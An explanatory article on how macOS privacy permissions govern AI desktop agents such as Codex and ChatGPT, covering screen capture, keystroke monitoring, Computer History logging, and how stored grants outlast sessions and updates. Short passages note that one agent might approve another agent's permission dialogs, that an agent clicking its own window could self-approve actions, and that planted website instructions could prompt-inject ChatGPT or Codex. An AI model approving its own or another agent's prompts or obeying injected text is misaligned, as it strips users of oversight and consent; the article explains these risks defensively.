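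Agent developers add their own restrictions. OpenAI says Codex can't authenticate as an administrator, and OpenWork tells users that it can't grant itself the permissions it needs. Codex also won't operate terminal apps or its own window through computer use, because doing so could bypass OpenAI's security policies. For instance, if Codex could click in its own window, it might approve an action it was supposed to ask the user about.

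That last restriction protects macOS's own dialogs, but not every window with an Allow button. An agent's request to use Calculator and Mail's warning about a missing subject both belong to ordinary apps, so another program with the Accessibility permission may be able to answer them. If a user runs two agents on the same Mac, one might be able to approve the other's requests.

### Sending one email

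Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, Maria, to say that a meeting has moved to three o'clock. The agent can do this in Mail by reading the accessibility tree, by using screenshots and synthetic input, or by sending Apple events. The table shows which permission the agent uses at each step.

| Step | Accessibility tree | Screenshots and synthetic input | Apple events |
|---|---|---|---|
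| Open Mail | None | None | None |
| Find Maria's address | Accessibility, to enter her name and read Mail's suggestion | Accessibility to type her name, Screen Recording to see the suggestion | Automation for Mail, to look for an earlier message from her |
| Start a new message | Accessibility | Screen Recording to find the button, Accessibility to click it | Automation for Mail |
| Enter the subject and text | Accessibility | Accessibility | Automation for Mail |
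| Check the draft | Accessibility | Screen Recording | Automation for Mail |
| Send the message | Accessibility | Accessibility | Automation for Mail |

The agent doesn't need Full Disk Access for any of this. It doesn't need the Contacts permission either, because Mail suggests Maria's address or has it in an old message.

Apple events give the agent the least access, since the user approves control of Mail and nothing else. The accessibility tree also requires only one permission, but that permission lets the agent operate the user's other apps too. Screenshots require two permissions and may expose whatever else is on the screen when the agent captures it. However, the agent's developer usually chooses the method.

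None of these permissions distinguishes between writing an email and sending it. Codex may ask before it takes a sensitive action, but macOS does not. A user who wants to check the message first can ask the agent for a draft and press Send themselves, though this relies on the agent following the instruction. The recipient can't easily tell whether the user or the agent sent the message, because it comes from the user's account either way.

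The agent could also send the message from a webmail page. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Chrome plugin that lets ChatGPT work on sites where the user is already signed in. The plugin requires a browser extension, whose permissions the user approves in Chrome. OpenAI lists Accessibility and Screen Recording as requirements only for operating desktop apps. If the agent works only through the extension, a user could refuse both macOS permissions and still have an agent that reads and sends email.

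### ChatGPT on a locked Mac

Locking a Mac keeps people from using its desktop, but it doesn't cancel permissions or close running apps. Agents respond to locking differently. OpenClaw, for example, ends any computer control in progress when the user locks the Mac. It doesn't unlock the Mac, and it doesn't resume the task after the user signs in again, so the user has to start a new one.

In May 2026, OpenAI let Codex operate apps on a locked Mac. Users could send a task from their phone, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" on the locked screen. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* says some people might find it dystopian for an AI to control a Mac out of the user's sight.

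Codex can operate apps on a locked Mac only if the user grants Accessibility and Screen Recording and also turns on locked use in Codex's settings. Turning on locked use installs an authorization plug-in, which takes part in the macOS unlocking process. When a task from a connected device needs an app, Codex checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task, then briefly unlocks the Mac and covers every display while the desktop is unlocked. If someone touches the keyboard or moves the pointer, Codex locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. According to OpenAI, other apps can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac.

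These safeguards mainly protect against someone at the Mac misusing the unlocked desktop. They don't limit what Codex can do there. The covered displays also prevent the owner from watching, so someone beside the Mac would know that Codex was active but not which messages it was reading.

In November 2026, Harveen Singh Chadha reported that ChatGPT had opened browser tabs on a locked Mac. Ordinary features of OpenAI's software could explain this without a lock screen failure. The most obvious is locked use, because ChatGPT's desktop app can run Codex sessions. With that feature on, the agent could unlock the Mac, open the tabs while the display was covered and leave them there.

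The Chrome extension can open new tabs, and it could probably do so while the Mac is locked because Chrome keeps running. An Apple event might also open a tab if the user had approved Automation for the browser. Neither method would require the agent to see the desktop or click on it.

The user may also have set up the task much earlier. In autumn 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, persistent agents that carry out recurring tasks without supervision (Information Age, *OpenAI unveils autonomous agents days after Australia apology*, 2026). Each dot has its own browser on a cloud computer, and tabs it opens there don't appear on the user's Mac. But Engadget lists dots among the agents with desktop clients, so a dot may be able to work on the Mac too.

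Tabs on a locked Mac fit all of these explanations but could also result from a flaw. Three facts would narrow down the cause: whether locked use was on, whether Chrome had OpenAI's extension, and which task was running. If the agent had clicked through a desktop app while locked use was off, that would be much stronger evidence that it had bypassed the lock screen.

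## Screen Recording and Input Monitoring: seeing the display and the keyboard

An agent needs the Screen Recording permission to see what a window looks like, for example to explain a chart or check the layout of a web page, because the Accessibility permission doesn't allow this. Input Monitoring lets an agent monitor what the user does with the keyboard, mouse and trackpad. Agents need it less often, partly because Accessibility overlaps with it.

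### What an app can capture

Recent versions of macOS list the Screen Recording permission as Screen & System Audio Recording. According to Apple, users can let an app record the screen and audio, or just the audio. An agent that transcribes online meetings may need only the audio.

An app with Screen Recording permission can capture a whole display or a single window, even if another window covers it. The app can take a screenshot or record continuously. TCC has no setting that limits the app to certain windows, so any such limit comes from the agent's own software.

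Without Screen Recording permission, an app can capture its own windows and the desktop background, but macOS leaves other apps' windows out of the image. An agent may then report an empty desktop when the user has a dozen windows open.

Users can still share a picture of the screen with an agent that doesn't have the Screen Recording permission. They can take a screenshot with the Mac's keyboard shortcut and drag it into the agent's window. Since macOS 14, an app can also ask macOS to show a picker, and then receives only the window or display the user chooses. Sharing this way works well for a single question but would be tedious in a task with many steps.

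### Why some apps need the permission for window titles

Any app outside the App Sandbox can get a list of the other apps that are running and where their windows are on the screen. Since macOS 10.15, the list has included the titles of those windows only if the app has the Screen Recording permission. A title can reveal the subject of an email, the name of a document or the person the user is chatting with.

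Some time trackers and window switchers request Screen Recording to read window titles, although they never take a screenshot. A time tracker needs the title to tell work on one client's document from work on another's. macOS has no narrower permission for titles, so the user has to let the app capture everything on the screen.

An app can also read titles through Accessibility. An agent that already has that permission needs Screen Recording only for images.

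### From screenshot to action

If a user asks an agent to recolour one bar in a chart, and the accessibility tree describes the whole chart as a single element, the agent has to work from images.

1. The agent's software asks macOS for a screenshot. TCC checks for a grant, and macOS returns the image.
2. The software usually shrinks the image, because models accept pictures only up to a certain size, and sends it to the model with the user's request.
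3. The model finds the bar and returns an action, such as a click at a particular point in the image.
4. The software converts that point to a position on the full-size display and sends the click, which requires Accessibility.
5. The software takes another screenshot, and the model checks whether it has selected the right bar.

Shrinking the image can make small text unreadable, so some agents let the model request a close-up. A task with 40 steps may produce 40 screenshots or more. The software often resends earlier screenshots with later requests so that the model can follow what has happened.

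If the model runs on the Mac, the screenshots can stay there. Most agents use models on a company's servers, so they have to send the screenshots to the company. Encryption protects the screenshots on the way, but the company has to decrypt them before the model can use them. TCC controls only whether the app may capture the screen. Where the app sends the screenshots and how long the company keeps them depend on the company's software and terms.

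OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* explains that OpenAI stores files uploaded through its Mac app in the cloud and keeps them tied to the user's account. OpenAI removes deleted chats and files within 30 days, but it may keep some content longer for legal or security reasons, or after separating it from the account. It may use content from individual users to improve its models unless they opt out. These rules cover chats and uploaded files, and OpenAI may treat the screenshots an agent takes during a task differently.

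When the user presses both Command keys, ChatGPT's Appshots feature attaches the frontmost window to the chat, rather than the whole screen. OpenAI says an Appshot includes a screenshot and any text that window's app makes available. That text may include content that isn't visible, such as parts of a document scrolled out of view.

### Incidental capture

A screenshot includes whatever is on the screen, whether or not the task requires it. For example, a screenshot taken while an agent fills in an expense form may also show a notification with a login code from the user's bank, a friend's message about her divorce, and a colleague's hospital appointment in the calendar behind the form.

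Full Disk Access exposes far more information than Screen Recording, but an agent has to open a file to read it. With Screen Recording, an agent can collect private information without looking for it. Even if the model ignores the friend's message, the message has left the Mac and may remain in the session record. A login code usually expires within minutes, but news of a divorce or an illness stays sensitive.

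The record can also spread to other people. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI began letting business customers share a read-only copy of a Codex chat with colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) says that Codex removes secrets that match known patterns from the copy, but that sensitive images and other content may remain, so users should check it before sharing. Software can recognise many access tokens by their format, but has much more trouble recognising that text in an image was meant for only one person.

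Closing unrelated windows before a task and turning on a Focus, the macOS mode that silences notifications, prevent much of this. These steps don't hide information inside the app the agent is using. For example, an agent asked to answer one email will probably also capture the list of other emails next to it.

### How an app follows the keyboard

macOS normally delivers a keystroke only to the active app. An app that wants to follow input elsewhere can create an event tap, which asks macOS to pass it events on their way to other apps.

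A listen-only event tap gives the app a copy of each event, and the original goes on to the other app unchanged. An active event tap, which requires Accessibility permission, can discard an event before it arrives or alter it, for example by changing one key into another.

Listening is also separate from sending, so an agent that types a reply in Mail doesn't need to know what the user is typing.

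A program that only monitors keystrokes gets an incomplete record of what the user writes. If the user pastes a paragraph, the program receives Command-V but not the paragraph. If the user clicks in the middle of a sentence and changes a word, the program has to infer where the new letters went. An agent that reads the text field through Accessibility gets the finished text.

### Whether Accessibility includes Input Monitoring

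Apple's guide to the privacy settings lists Accessibility and Input Monitoring separately and doesn't make clear whether an app with Accessibility can also monitor the keyboard. Apple's macOS 27 description of Device Control and Data Access is clearer because it includes following what the user types.

Apple's programming tools fit that description. One of them, the global event monitor, gives a program keystrokes meant for other apps if it has Accessibility permission. In May 2026 a developer reported on Apple's forum that a listen-only event tap failed on macOS 15 until the user granted Accessibility. The tap then worked, although the app didn't always appear in the Input Monitoring list. The app had requested both permissions, so the report isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with Apple's wording.

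Accessibility therefore seems to let an app monitor the keyboard, and did so before macOS 27. Users who want to know which apps can follow their typing should check both the Accessibility and Input Monitoring lists, because an app missing from Input Monitoring may still be able to monitor the keyboard.

In this respect, macOS 27 seems to have changed the description more than the behaviour. The new wording also mentions capturing the screen, but an agent that needs images will probably still need Screen Recording as well.

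### Secure text entry

macOS has a further protection for passwords, called secure text entry or secure input. When the user clicks in a standard password field, the app turns the protection on. Until the user leaves the field, macOS delivers keystrokes only to that app and withholds them from event taps, even those of programs with Input Monitoring or Accessibility. Apple's Terminal also has a menu command that protects everything typed in its windows.

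The dots in a password field hide the password from screenshots, and standard password fields also hide their contents from accessibility tools. But if the user clicks a button to show the password, it may become ordinary text that an agent can capture or read. Many websites also use ordinary fields for login codes. Secure text entry protects only what the user types while it is on, so it doesn't help in either case.

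It can also stop legitimate tools from working. A program that expands abbreviations can't read what the user types in a password field, and if an app fails to turn the protection off afterwards, the program stops working in every app. An agent that no longer responds when the user holds down its dictation key may have the same problem.

### Which agent features need Input Monitoring

Most agent features don't need Input Monitoring. An app can register an ordinary shortcut, such as Option-Space, with macOS. The system then notifies the app when the user presses that combination, without revealing other keystrokes. The app usually has to watch the keyboard if a shortcut uses only modifier keys, such as the two Command keys for an Appshot, or if the user holds down a key while speaking.

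| Feature | Input Monitoring | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing in other apps | No | Accessibility |
| Taking screenshots | No | Screen Recording |
| Ordinary keyboard shortcut | No | None |
| Shortcut made only of modifier keys | Usually, unless the app has Accessibility | Depends on what the shortcut does |
| Dictation | Only if the user holds a key that the app has to watch for | Microphone, and usually Accessibility to enter text in other apps |
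| Activity record in Computer History | Apparently not | Accessibility |

Codex's Record & Replay, which OpenAI introduced for business customers in June 2026, also has to observe the user. The user demonstrates a task once, and Codex turns it into a reusable set of instructions called a skill. The feature depends on Computer Use, OpenAI's software for operating desktop apps. OpenAI advises users to record only the task and to keep passwords and other sensitive data out of the demonstration.

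Recording a single demonstration has a clear beginning and end. Computer History can continue all day.

### What Computer History records

OpenAI released Computer History on 13 August 2026 so that ChatGPT and Codex could answer questions about a user's earlier work without the user having to explain it at length. International Business Times' *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature Turns Your Mac Clicks and Keystrokes* describes a demonstration in which the assistant found the last document an OpenAI employee had edited and checked whether he had shared it on Slack.

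Computer History replaced Chronicle, an experimental version that relied on screenshots and needed both Screen Recording and Accessibility, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. Computer History records events instead of screenshots, and OpenAI says it captures no audio. In *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, Constantin (2026) lists the events as clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, and calls the feature "narrower than it sounds".

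Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that Computer History can read window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser and the names of buttons the user clicks. It also reads what the user types into fields, except masked password fields. It can't capture photos or call audio, but it can read a photo's file name and a call's live captions. In a test by digital forensics researchers, two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events.

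### Where the history goes

The ChatGPT app keeps the raw events in protected storage on the Mac and later deletes them. From time to time, it starts a hidden chat session in which a model on OpenAI's servers summarizes recent events.

In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the reviewer got a new summary every ten minutes. One summary, almost 700 words long, described the article he was writing, the documentation he had open and a screenshot he was about to upload. It also named a colleague, Federico Viticci, and noted that their conversation in Messages had been briefly active. Even without any images, the record incidentally captured the colleague because he and the reviewer had exchanged a few messages.

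If answering a later question requires one of the summaries, the app sends it back to OpenAI with the question. Kaspersky reports that OpenAI then stores it under the same rules as the user's other chats. OpenAI's promise not to keep the event files on its servers therefore doesn't cover summaries of those files sent this way. Deleting a summary from the Mac may not delete a copy that is already in a chat.

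### Turning it on

OpenAI tells users to turn on Computer History on the Integrations page of the app's settings. They must also have enabled Memories, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. macOS asks for any missing permissions.

OpenAI first released Computer History to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A week later, it extended the feature to Business customers in those regions. A company's administrator has to enable the feature before employees can choose to use it.

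Users can exclude particular apps and websites, or allow only the ones they list. Allowing only listed ones is safer because newly installed apps aren't recorded unless the user adds them. The MacStories reviewer began by excluding three password managers and expected to exclude more apps as he learned what the feature collected.

When setting up the feature, users also agree to pause it during audio and video calls so that they don't record other people without consent. The reviewer doubted that many would remember to do this, although pausing takes only a click in the menu bar. OpenAI gives similar advice about sensitive messages.

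### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

Most of the criticism concerns the unencrypted summaries. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes told Help Net Security that they could give infostealers, malware that copies valuable data from a computer, a ready-made outline of someone's workday. Kaspersky says the files contain no passwords or card numbers but have enough detail for a criminal to write a convincing email posing as the victim's boss. Both companies sell security software, but OpenAI also admits the weakness.

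As with the Messages plugin, people who write to the user don't know about the feature. Kaspersky points out that a summary may preserve the substance of a message that its sender had set to disappear.

OpenAI's Ari Weinstein responded to privacy concerns on X by saying that the feature automatically leaves out private browsing, and that users can exclude apps and websites and delete individual entries, according to International Business Times. OpenAI has also said it doesn't train its models on data collected through Computer History.

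These controls are useful, but users have to anticipate which apps will show something private, and the people they write to have no controls. The controls also don't make the remaining summaries harder to steal. OpenAI already keeps the raw events in storage that other apps can't normally open, so it could presumably protect the summaries in the same way, though this would make it harder for users to open or edit the files themselves.

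OpenAI acknowledges a second risk, prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads as though they came from the user. If someone visits a website containing malicious instructions while Computer History is on, ChatGPT or Codex might follow them, even though the user never asked either one to read the page.

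## How macOS stores a permission and why it outlasts the session

Turning off Computer History stops ChatGPT from recording new events, but ChatGPT keeps the Accessibility permission that the feature needed. macOS stores that permission in its own database, separate from the settings in OpenAI's app. The record stays there until someone changes or removes it, even months after the user finished the task that needed it.

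### The two databases

TCC keeps its records in SQLite database files. One file covers the whole Mac, and each user account has its own. The system database holds the permissions with the widest reach, including Full Disk Access, Accessibility, Screen Recording and Input Monitoring. Each per-user database holds approvals for the camera, contacts, Automation and the Documents folder.

On a shared Mac, if one person gives a terminal app Full Disk Access, the app also has it when someone else logs in and opens it. Unix permissions still keep each person out of the other's private files. But an agent that the second person runs in that terminal can read the second person's own mail, even though they never approved this.

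A guide written for macOS 11 by Rainforest QA, a software testing company, says that System Integrity Protection (SIP) prevents programs from editing either database, while a program with Full Disk Access can read both. The per-user database seems to have been less secure than the guide says. According to a comment in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer change the user's privacy settings because Apple moved that database in macOS 27. Before the move, a program that the user had trusted only with files could apparently have given itself access to other resources, such as contacts, without any dialog.

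In the macOS 27 beta, apps can no longer access the local TCC database directly, according to a single line in Apple's release notes quoted in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026). The system database stayed where it was. Both databases can still be changed on a Mac whose owner has turned SIP off.

The move also stopped apps from reading the per-user file. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a backup program says the program used to test for Full Disk Access by trying to read that file. The test now fails even when the user has granted the permission. Apple's Kevin Elliott replied that macOS gives apps no general way to check whether they have Full Disk Access, and suggested trying to read the files that the backup needs. An agent that displays its own Full Disk Access status therefore probably relies on a similar test, which can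 fail for reasons other than a missing permission.

### What a record contains

Apple doesn't document the format of these databases. In *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, an Apple engineer warns developers that software relying on the format will probably break at some point. Outsiders know about it from examining the files. The table shows a simplified version of the record that Rainforest QA found after giving Apple's Terminal Full Disk Access.

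| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Service | `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAllFiles` | Full Disk Access |
| Client | `com.apple.Terminal` | The Terminal app |
| Decision | 2 | Allowed |
| Reason | 3 | Set by the user |
| Code requirement | Identifier `com.apple.Terminal`, signed by Apple | The test that a program must pass to use the grant |
| Last modified | 4 February 2021 | When the record last changed |

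The service is the protected resource. Each service has an internal name, and some are clearer than the labels in System Settings. Input Monitoring, for example, is `kTCCServiceListenEvent`, and a separate service, `kTCCServicePostEvent`, covers sending keystrokes.

The client is the program that requests access. For an ordinary app, the record contains its bundle identifier, a name the developer chooses and builds into every copy. A command-line tool usually has no bundle identifier, so the record contains its full path on disk.

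The decision can be denied, unknown, allowed or limited. macOS stores a record for a refusal as well as for an approval. "Limited" would suit an app allowed to see only a few chosen photos, although Rainforest QA wasn't sure whether macOS used it.

The reason field holds a code for how the decision came about. Rainforest QA found 12 codes by examining the tccd program, including codes for a user's consent, a user's setting and an organisation's policy. The field doesn't record why the user wanted to grant access. If someone gives an agent Full Disk Access to find a lost invoice, the field shows only that the user set the permission.

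The code requirement stops a fake app from using the permissions that the user granted to the real one. Anyone can build an app with the identifier `com.apple.Terminal`, but it won't meet Terminal's code requirement unless Apple signed it.

Records for Automation have two more fields, which identify the app that the client may control and the code requirement for that app.

### Why closing the chat changes nothing

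A record connects a program to a resource. It has no field for a task, a session or a purpose, and it doesn't even include the sentence in the dialog that explains the request.

TCC therefore doesn't distinguish between an agent that looks up one dentist's name in Messages and one that reads the whole archive every night. When the user closes the chat, the agent's software may end the session and clear its own approvals, as Claude Code does with its list of apps, but the TCC permission remains because TCC has no record of the session. The Eclectic Light Company describes consent as lasting until the user changes it, with screen recording as a recent exception.

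Newer records have fields that could tie a decision to a shorter period. *Full Transparency*, by the security company Huntress, shows a record with fields for a process number (which identifies one running copy of a program), an identifier for one startup of the Mac, and the time of the last reminder. None of these fields held a meaningful value in the example, which came from a security tool. The forensic tool Plaso also lists a database table for expired records, so the format has allowed for permissions that expire.

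Even a grant tied to one running process could outlast a session, because a user may leave a desktop agent open for a week and give it 30 unrelated tasks in that time.

### Why grants survive restarts and updates

The databases are files on disk, so restarting the Mac doesn't affect them. Apple's engineer uses this in advice to developers who test apps on virtual Macs, which run as software inside another computer. They can approve an app's permissions once, shut the virtual Mac down and copy it, and the app will have the same permissions in every copy.

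An app can keep its grants after an update replaces its code, because TCC recognises it by the code requirement rather than by its exact code. This requirement normally comes from the app's designated requirement, a rule in its code signature for recognising later versions. According to Indie Stack's *Explicit Requirement Satisfied*, the default rule checks that the bundle identifier and the chain of signing certificates are the same as before, so an update from the same developer passes.

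For apps from outside the App Store, the rule usually refers to the developer's team identifier, a code that Apple assigns, not a particular certificate. A developer can therefore replace a certificate, as OpenAI has done, without users losing their grants. If another company buys an app and signs it under its own team identifier, macOS normally treats the app as a different program.

The default requirement doesn't include a version number or describe what the app does. If an update turns a chat app into one that runs commands on the Mac, the new version can use every permission that people gave the old one, as long as the identifier and the developer's signature still match.

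The rule works badly for software without a proper developer signature. An ad hoc signature shows whether someone has altered the code but doesn't identify who made it. In *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?*, a developer asks why users have to approve the app again after each update. An Apple engineer answers that an ad hoc signature gives macOS no stable requirement, so the system can't recognize the new version as the same app.

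This affects people who build open-source agents themselves. OpenClaw calls macOS grants "fragile" and recommends signing with a real Apple certificate, keeping the same bundle identifier and running the app from the same path.

| Change | Likely effect on existing grants |
|---|---|
| The Mac restarts | None |
| The same developer signs an update | None |
| The developer gets a new certificate under the same team identifier | Usually none |
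| Another developer signs the app | macOS asks again |
| Someone rebuilds the app with an ad hoc signature | macOS asks again, or the prompt fails to appear |
| The bundle identifier changes | macOS treats it as a new app |
| The app moves to another folder | OpenClaw warns that macOS may treat it as new |

OpenClaw's release and development versions have different bundle identifiers, so a grant to one doesn't cover the other. The warning about paths may be too strong for ordinary apps, whose records contain an identifier and no path. But macOS identifies many command-line tools only by their path. Some version managers put each release of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript tools, in its own folder, so a grant to one release may not apply to the next.

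System Settings doesn't always show a failed match. OpenClaw describes cases in which the Accessibility switch stays on but the agent can't click anything, because the stored requirement fits only an older build. The remedy is to remove the app from the list, add it again and restart it.

### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a user's desktop agent summarizes the week's work every Friday. It has no special permissions, so it relies on project files in ordinary folders.

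- **Monday.** The user can't find an invoice and turns on Full Disk Access so that the agent can search old email. macOS stores the grant. The agent finds the invoice, and the user closes the chat.
- **Wednesday.** The agent installs an update. The new version has the same identifier and comes from the same developer, so it meets the code requirement in Monday's record. macOS doesn't ask the user anything.
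- **Friday.** The scheduled summary starts while the user is at lunch. The agent tries to read Mail's files, tccd finds Monday's record, and the attempt succeeds. The summary now includes details from the user's email.

The user never changed the Friday task. It couldn't have read Mail's files the previous Friday, but it could after the user granted access on Monday for an invoice search. The version of the program that read the email on Friday didn't exist when the user made that decision.

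The user approved a search they were watching, but the permission also covered an unattended job they may not have been thinking about. Many users would be happy with a better summary. If the user had turned the permission off after finding the invoice, the summary would not have changed.

Permissions granted under the old rules may last a long time. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the changes in the macOS 27.3 beta apply only to new requests and that existing permissions remain valid.

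### Turning off the switch

Users usually end a grant by turning off the app's switch in System Settings. This changes the stored decision to a refusal, and later requests fail without a prompt. Some lists also have a minus button, which removes the app's entry. macOS then has no decision on record, so the app can prompt the user again.

Either change can take a while to affect a program that is already running. OpenClaw notes that a running process can keep its Accessibility status in memory until it quits. macOS normally checks file access when a program opens a file, so a program that already has a database open may be able to keep reading it. Users who withdraw a permission should therefore also quit the agent. Closing its window isn't enough on a Mac, and if the agent has a background service, that may need to be stopped too. Quitting doesn't recall anything the agent has already copied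 or sent to its model.

System Settings doesn't list every program that has access. In *Issue: Plain Executables Do Not Appear Under "Screen & System Audio Recording"*, a developer reports that in macOS 26.1, programs not packaged as apps could request and receive Screen Recording permission and capture the whole display. They never appeared in the list, so the user had no switch to turn off. An Apple engineer called this a bug and had seen reports of the same problem with Full Disk Access. Another developer wrote that Apple had fixed a similar fault with Accessibility in the 26.3 beta.

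The hidden folder access that an Open dialog creates is even harder to withdraw. According to *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, it lasts until the user resets all of the app's permissions and restarts the Mac. One reader replied that doing this had no effect.

### Resetting permissions with tccutil

Apple includes a command-line tool, tccutil, that deletes TCC's records. OpenClaw gives this example, which removes its Accessibility record:

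`sudo tccutil reset Accessibility ai.openclaw.mac`

The word after "reset" is the permission, and the last part is the app's bundle identifier. Using `All` as the permission clears everything TCC has stored for the app. Leaving out the identifier clears the permission for every app, which could disable a screen reader or backup program the user depends on.

A reset can also leave entries behind in System Settings. In 2023, the Eclectic Light Company recommended checking the lists afterwards and deleting any that remain.

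A reset also deletes refusals, unlike turning off the switch, so an app that the user had refused can ask again. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* (2024), part of a catalogue of attack techniques, describes how the Mac malware XCSSET exploited this by resetting TCC's records when it couldn't open the user's folders, then trying again. If the user wants to keep an agent but not trust it with email, a stored refusal is better than a reset.

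### Deleting the app

Apple doesn't appear to document what happens to a grant when the user deletes the app. macOS stores the record in TCC's database, not in the app, so dragging the app to the Trash doesn't by itself remove the record. If the record remains and the user reinstalls the agent, the new copy will meet the old code requirement and may have the old copy's access from the start.

It is safer to assume that the grant remains after the agent's app is deleted. The user can turn off or reset the agent's permissions before deleting the app. After deletion, tccutil may not accept the app's identifier.

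### Grants from an administrator

An organisation can approve permissions on its Macs through device management, the system it uses to set and enforce their settings. According to Huntress, macOS stores these approvals in a separate overrides file, and System Settings sometimes doesn't show them. Huntress found that one management product had given Full Disk Access to bash, a program that runs typed commands, although only the product's own software needed it. The approval was in the overrides file but not in System Settings or the TCC database.

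The user's switch and tccutil probably can't end a grant of this kind, because neither changes the organisation's policy. The administrator has to change or remove the configuration profile that created the grant.

A new version of macOS can also interrupt managed grants. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an administrator reports that profiles that automatically approved Accessibility on macOS 15 and 26 stopped working on the macOS 27 beta.

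### The monthly question about screen recording

Screen Recording is the main exception to the rule that macOS asks only once. Since macOS 15 Sequoia, which Apple released in September 2024, users have had to reconfirm the permission periodically. They see an alert that the app is "requesting to bypass the system private window picker" and can record the screen and audio, including personal information. One button allows access for a month, and the other opens System Settings.

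Early test versions of macOS Sequoia showed the alert every week and after every restart. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reports that Apple switched to a monthly alert in August, before the release. Apple dropped the alert after restarts at the same time. In the October release notes for a beta of macOS 15.1, Apple promised fewer alerts for apps that people use regularly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024). A person who uses a screen-reading agent every day may therefore see the alert less often than someone who rarely uses one.

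Those release notes refer to apps that use older capture functions, but newer functions trigger the alert too. In *help with "App is Requesting to Bypass System Private Window Picker" alert*, a developer rewrote an app's capture code to use Apple's current functions, but the alert still appeared, even in a new test app. When an Apple engineer reproduced the problem, the first attempt to capture the screen brought up the normal permission request and the second brought up the monthly alert.

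macOS 15.2 added another prompt. Fortinet, a security company whose software can take screenshots of employees' Macs, found that it appeared when the software captured the screen, even though the user had already agreed. If the user ignored it, it disappeared after 15 seconds.

### Whether the reminder helps

Mac developers mostly disliked the alert. *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (2024) collects dozens of their reactions. Matt Birchler counted 16 apps that would ask him each month. Adam Engst of TidBITS argued that nobody who had approved an app the first time would refuse it later because of the new wording.

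John C. Welch made the strongest argument for a reminder. If a user has to approve an app only once, an app that looks legitimate could keep taking screenshots and uploading them, and the user would probably never know. Nick Heer added that an app may become malicious after an update or a change of owner. But he doubted that Apple's alert would help, because it doesn't show who the developer is or whether the developer has changed.

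Heer is right that the alert leaves out useful information. A person deciding whether to keep an agent's permission would want to know when the agent last captured the screen, how often it does so and whether a new company now runs it. Without those facts, most people will approve an agent if they recognize its name. The alert still gives them a chance to notice an agent they had forgotten about, which is more than macOS 15 did for Full Disk Access or Accessibility.

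Starting with macOS 15.1, organisations can suppress the monthly alert on Macs they manage. According to Fortinet, the user still has to approve screen capture initially. Apple's deployment guide still listed the option to suppress the alert in July 2026, with the alert on by default, so the recurring approval was probably still in use then.

### The Persistent Content Capture entitlement

A developer can avoid the alert in two ways. One is Apple's picker, which is impractical for an agent's longer tasks. The other is the Persistent Content Capture entitlement, which allows ongoing access to the screen.

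Developers discovered the entitlement in August 2024, when Apple had published almost nothing about how to get it. Later that month, Apple added a request form and explained that the entitlement was meant for Virtual Network Computing (VNC) apps, which let a person see and control a computer remotely. Most AI agents don't fit that description. The developer who had rewritten the capture code decided not to apply, because that would have meant lying about the app's purpose.

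Apple hadn't widened the entitlement by June 2026, judging by *MDM: Persistent Content Capture*, where a developer complained that it was available only for VNC products and that organisations couldn't approve its use in advance through device management. Apple thanked the developer for the request but didn't commit to any change. In *Requested access to the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement*, another developer had waited two months without an answer.

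System Settings lists Remote Desktop as a separate permission for this kind of access. A developer's test in *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status* showed that granting Remote Desktop alone didn't register as Screen Recording, so anyone checking which programs can see the screen has to look at both lists.

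## How programs started by an agent use its permissions

The permission lists in System Settings leave out most of the programs that use those permissions. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and hardly any of them will be listed. Those commands can still read Mail's files if the agent runs in a terminal with Full Disk Access, because macOS usually checks the terminal's permissions rather than each command's.

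The responsible process is the program whose grants macOS checks. To find it, macOS starts with the program that made the request and works back through the programs that launched it. The Eclectic Light Company calls this path the attribution chain and explains that it normally ends at an app with its own windows, since command-line tools can't support TCC's dialogs.

### A command in Terminal

The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* traces the command `ls ~/Library/Calendars` through the system log of macOS 10.14 Mojave. This command lists the files in the folder where the Calendar app keeps its data.

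In the first log entries, `ls` was the program seeking access and Terminal was the responsible app. TCC checked for Full Disk Access, which Terminal didn't have, then checked the narrower permission for calendars and showed a dialog in Terminal's name. The blog's author denied access, and `ls` returned an error.

The author then closed Terminal, added it to the Full Disk Access list, reopened it and ran the same command. TCC again traced `ls` to Terminal, found the grant and allowed the listing without a dialog.

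Bash was running between `ls` and Terminal. It is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and starts the programs they name. TCC skipped bash and went on to Terminal. An agent adds more programs to the chain, but they don't change where it ends. The log study is eight years old, but the blog still described the chain the same way for macOS 26.4.

Terminal can request access to calendars without giving a reason. Other apps must supply a sentence explaining why they need access, and if it is missing, TCC refuses the request without showing a dialog. A command that brings up a dialog in Terminal may therefore fail in another app whose developer didn't anticipate the need for calendar access and left the explanation out.

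### Qt Creator and the programs it launched

Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* describes this problem in Qt Creator, an app for writing and testing software. The developers kept adding explanations for access to contacts, calendars and photos, though the app itself used none of this data.

Qt Creator included these explanations because of the apps that developers were still building. When developers ran their apps from Qt Creator, macOS treated Qt Creator as responsible for them. An app that needed the user's contacts therefore worked only if Qt Creator contained the explanation for requesting them.

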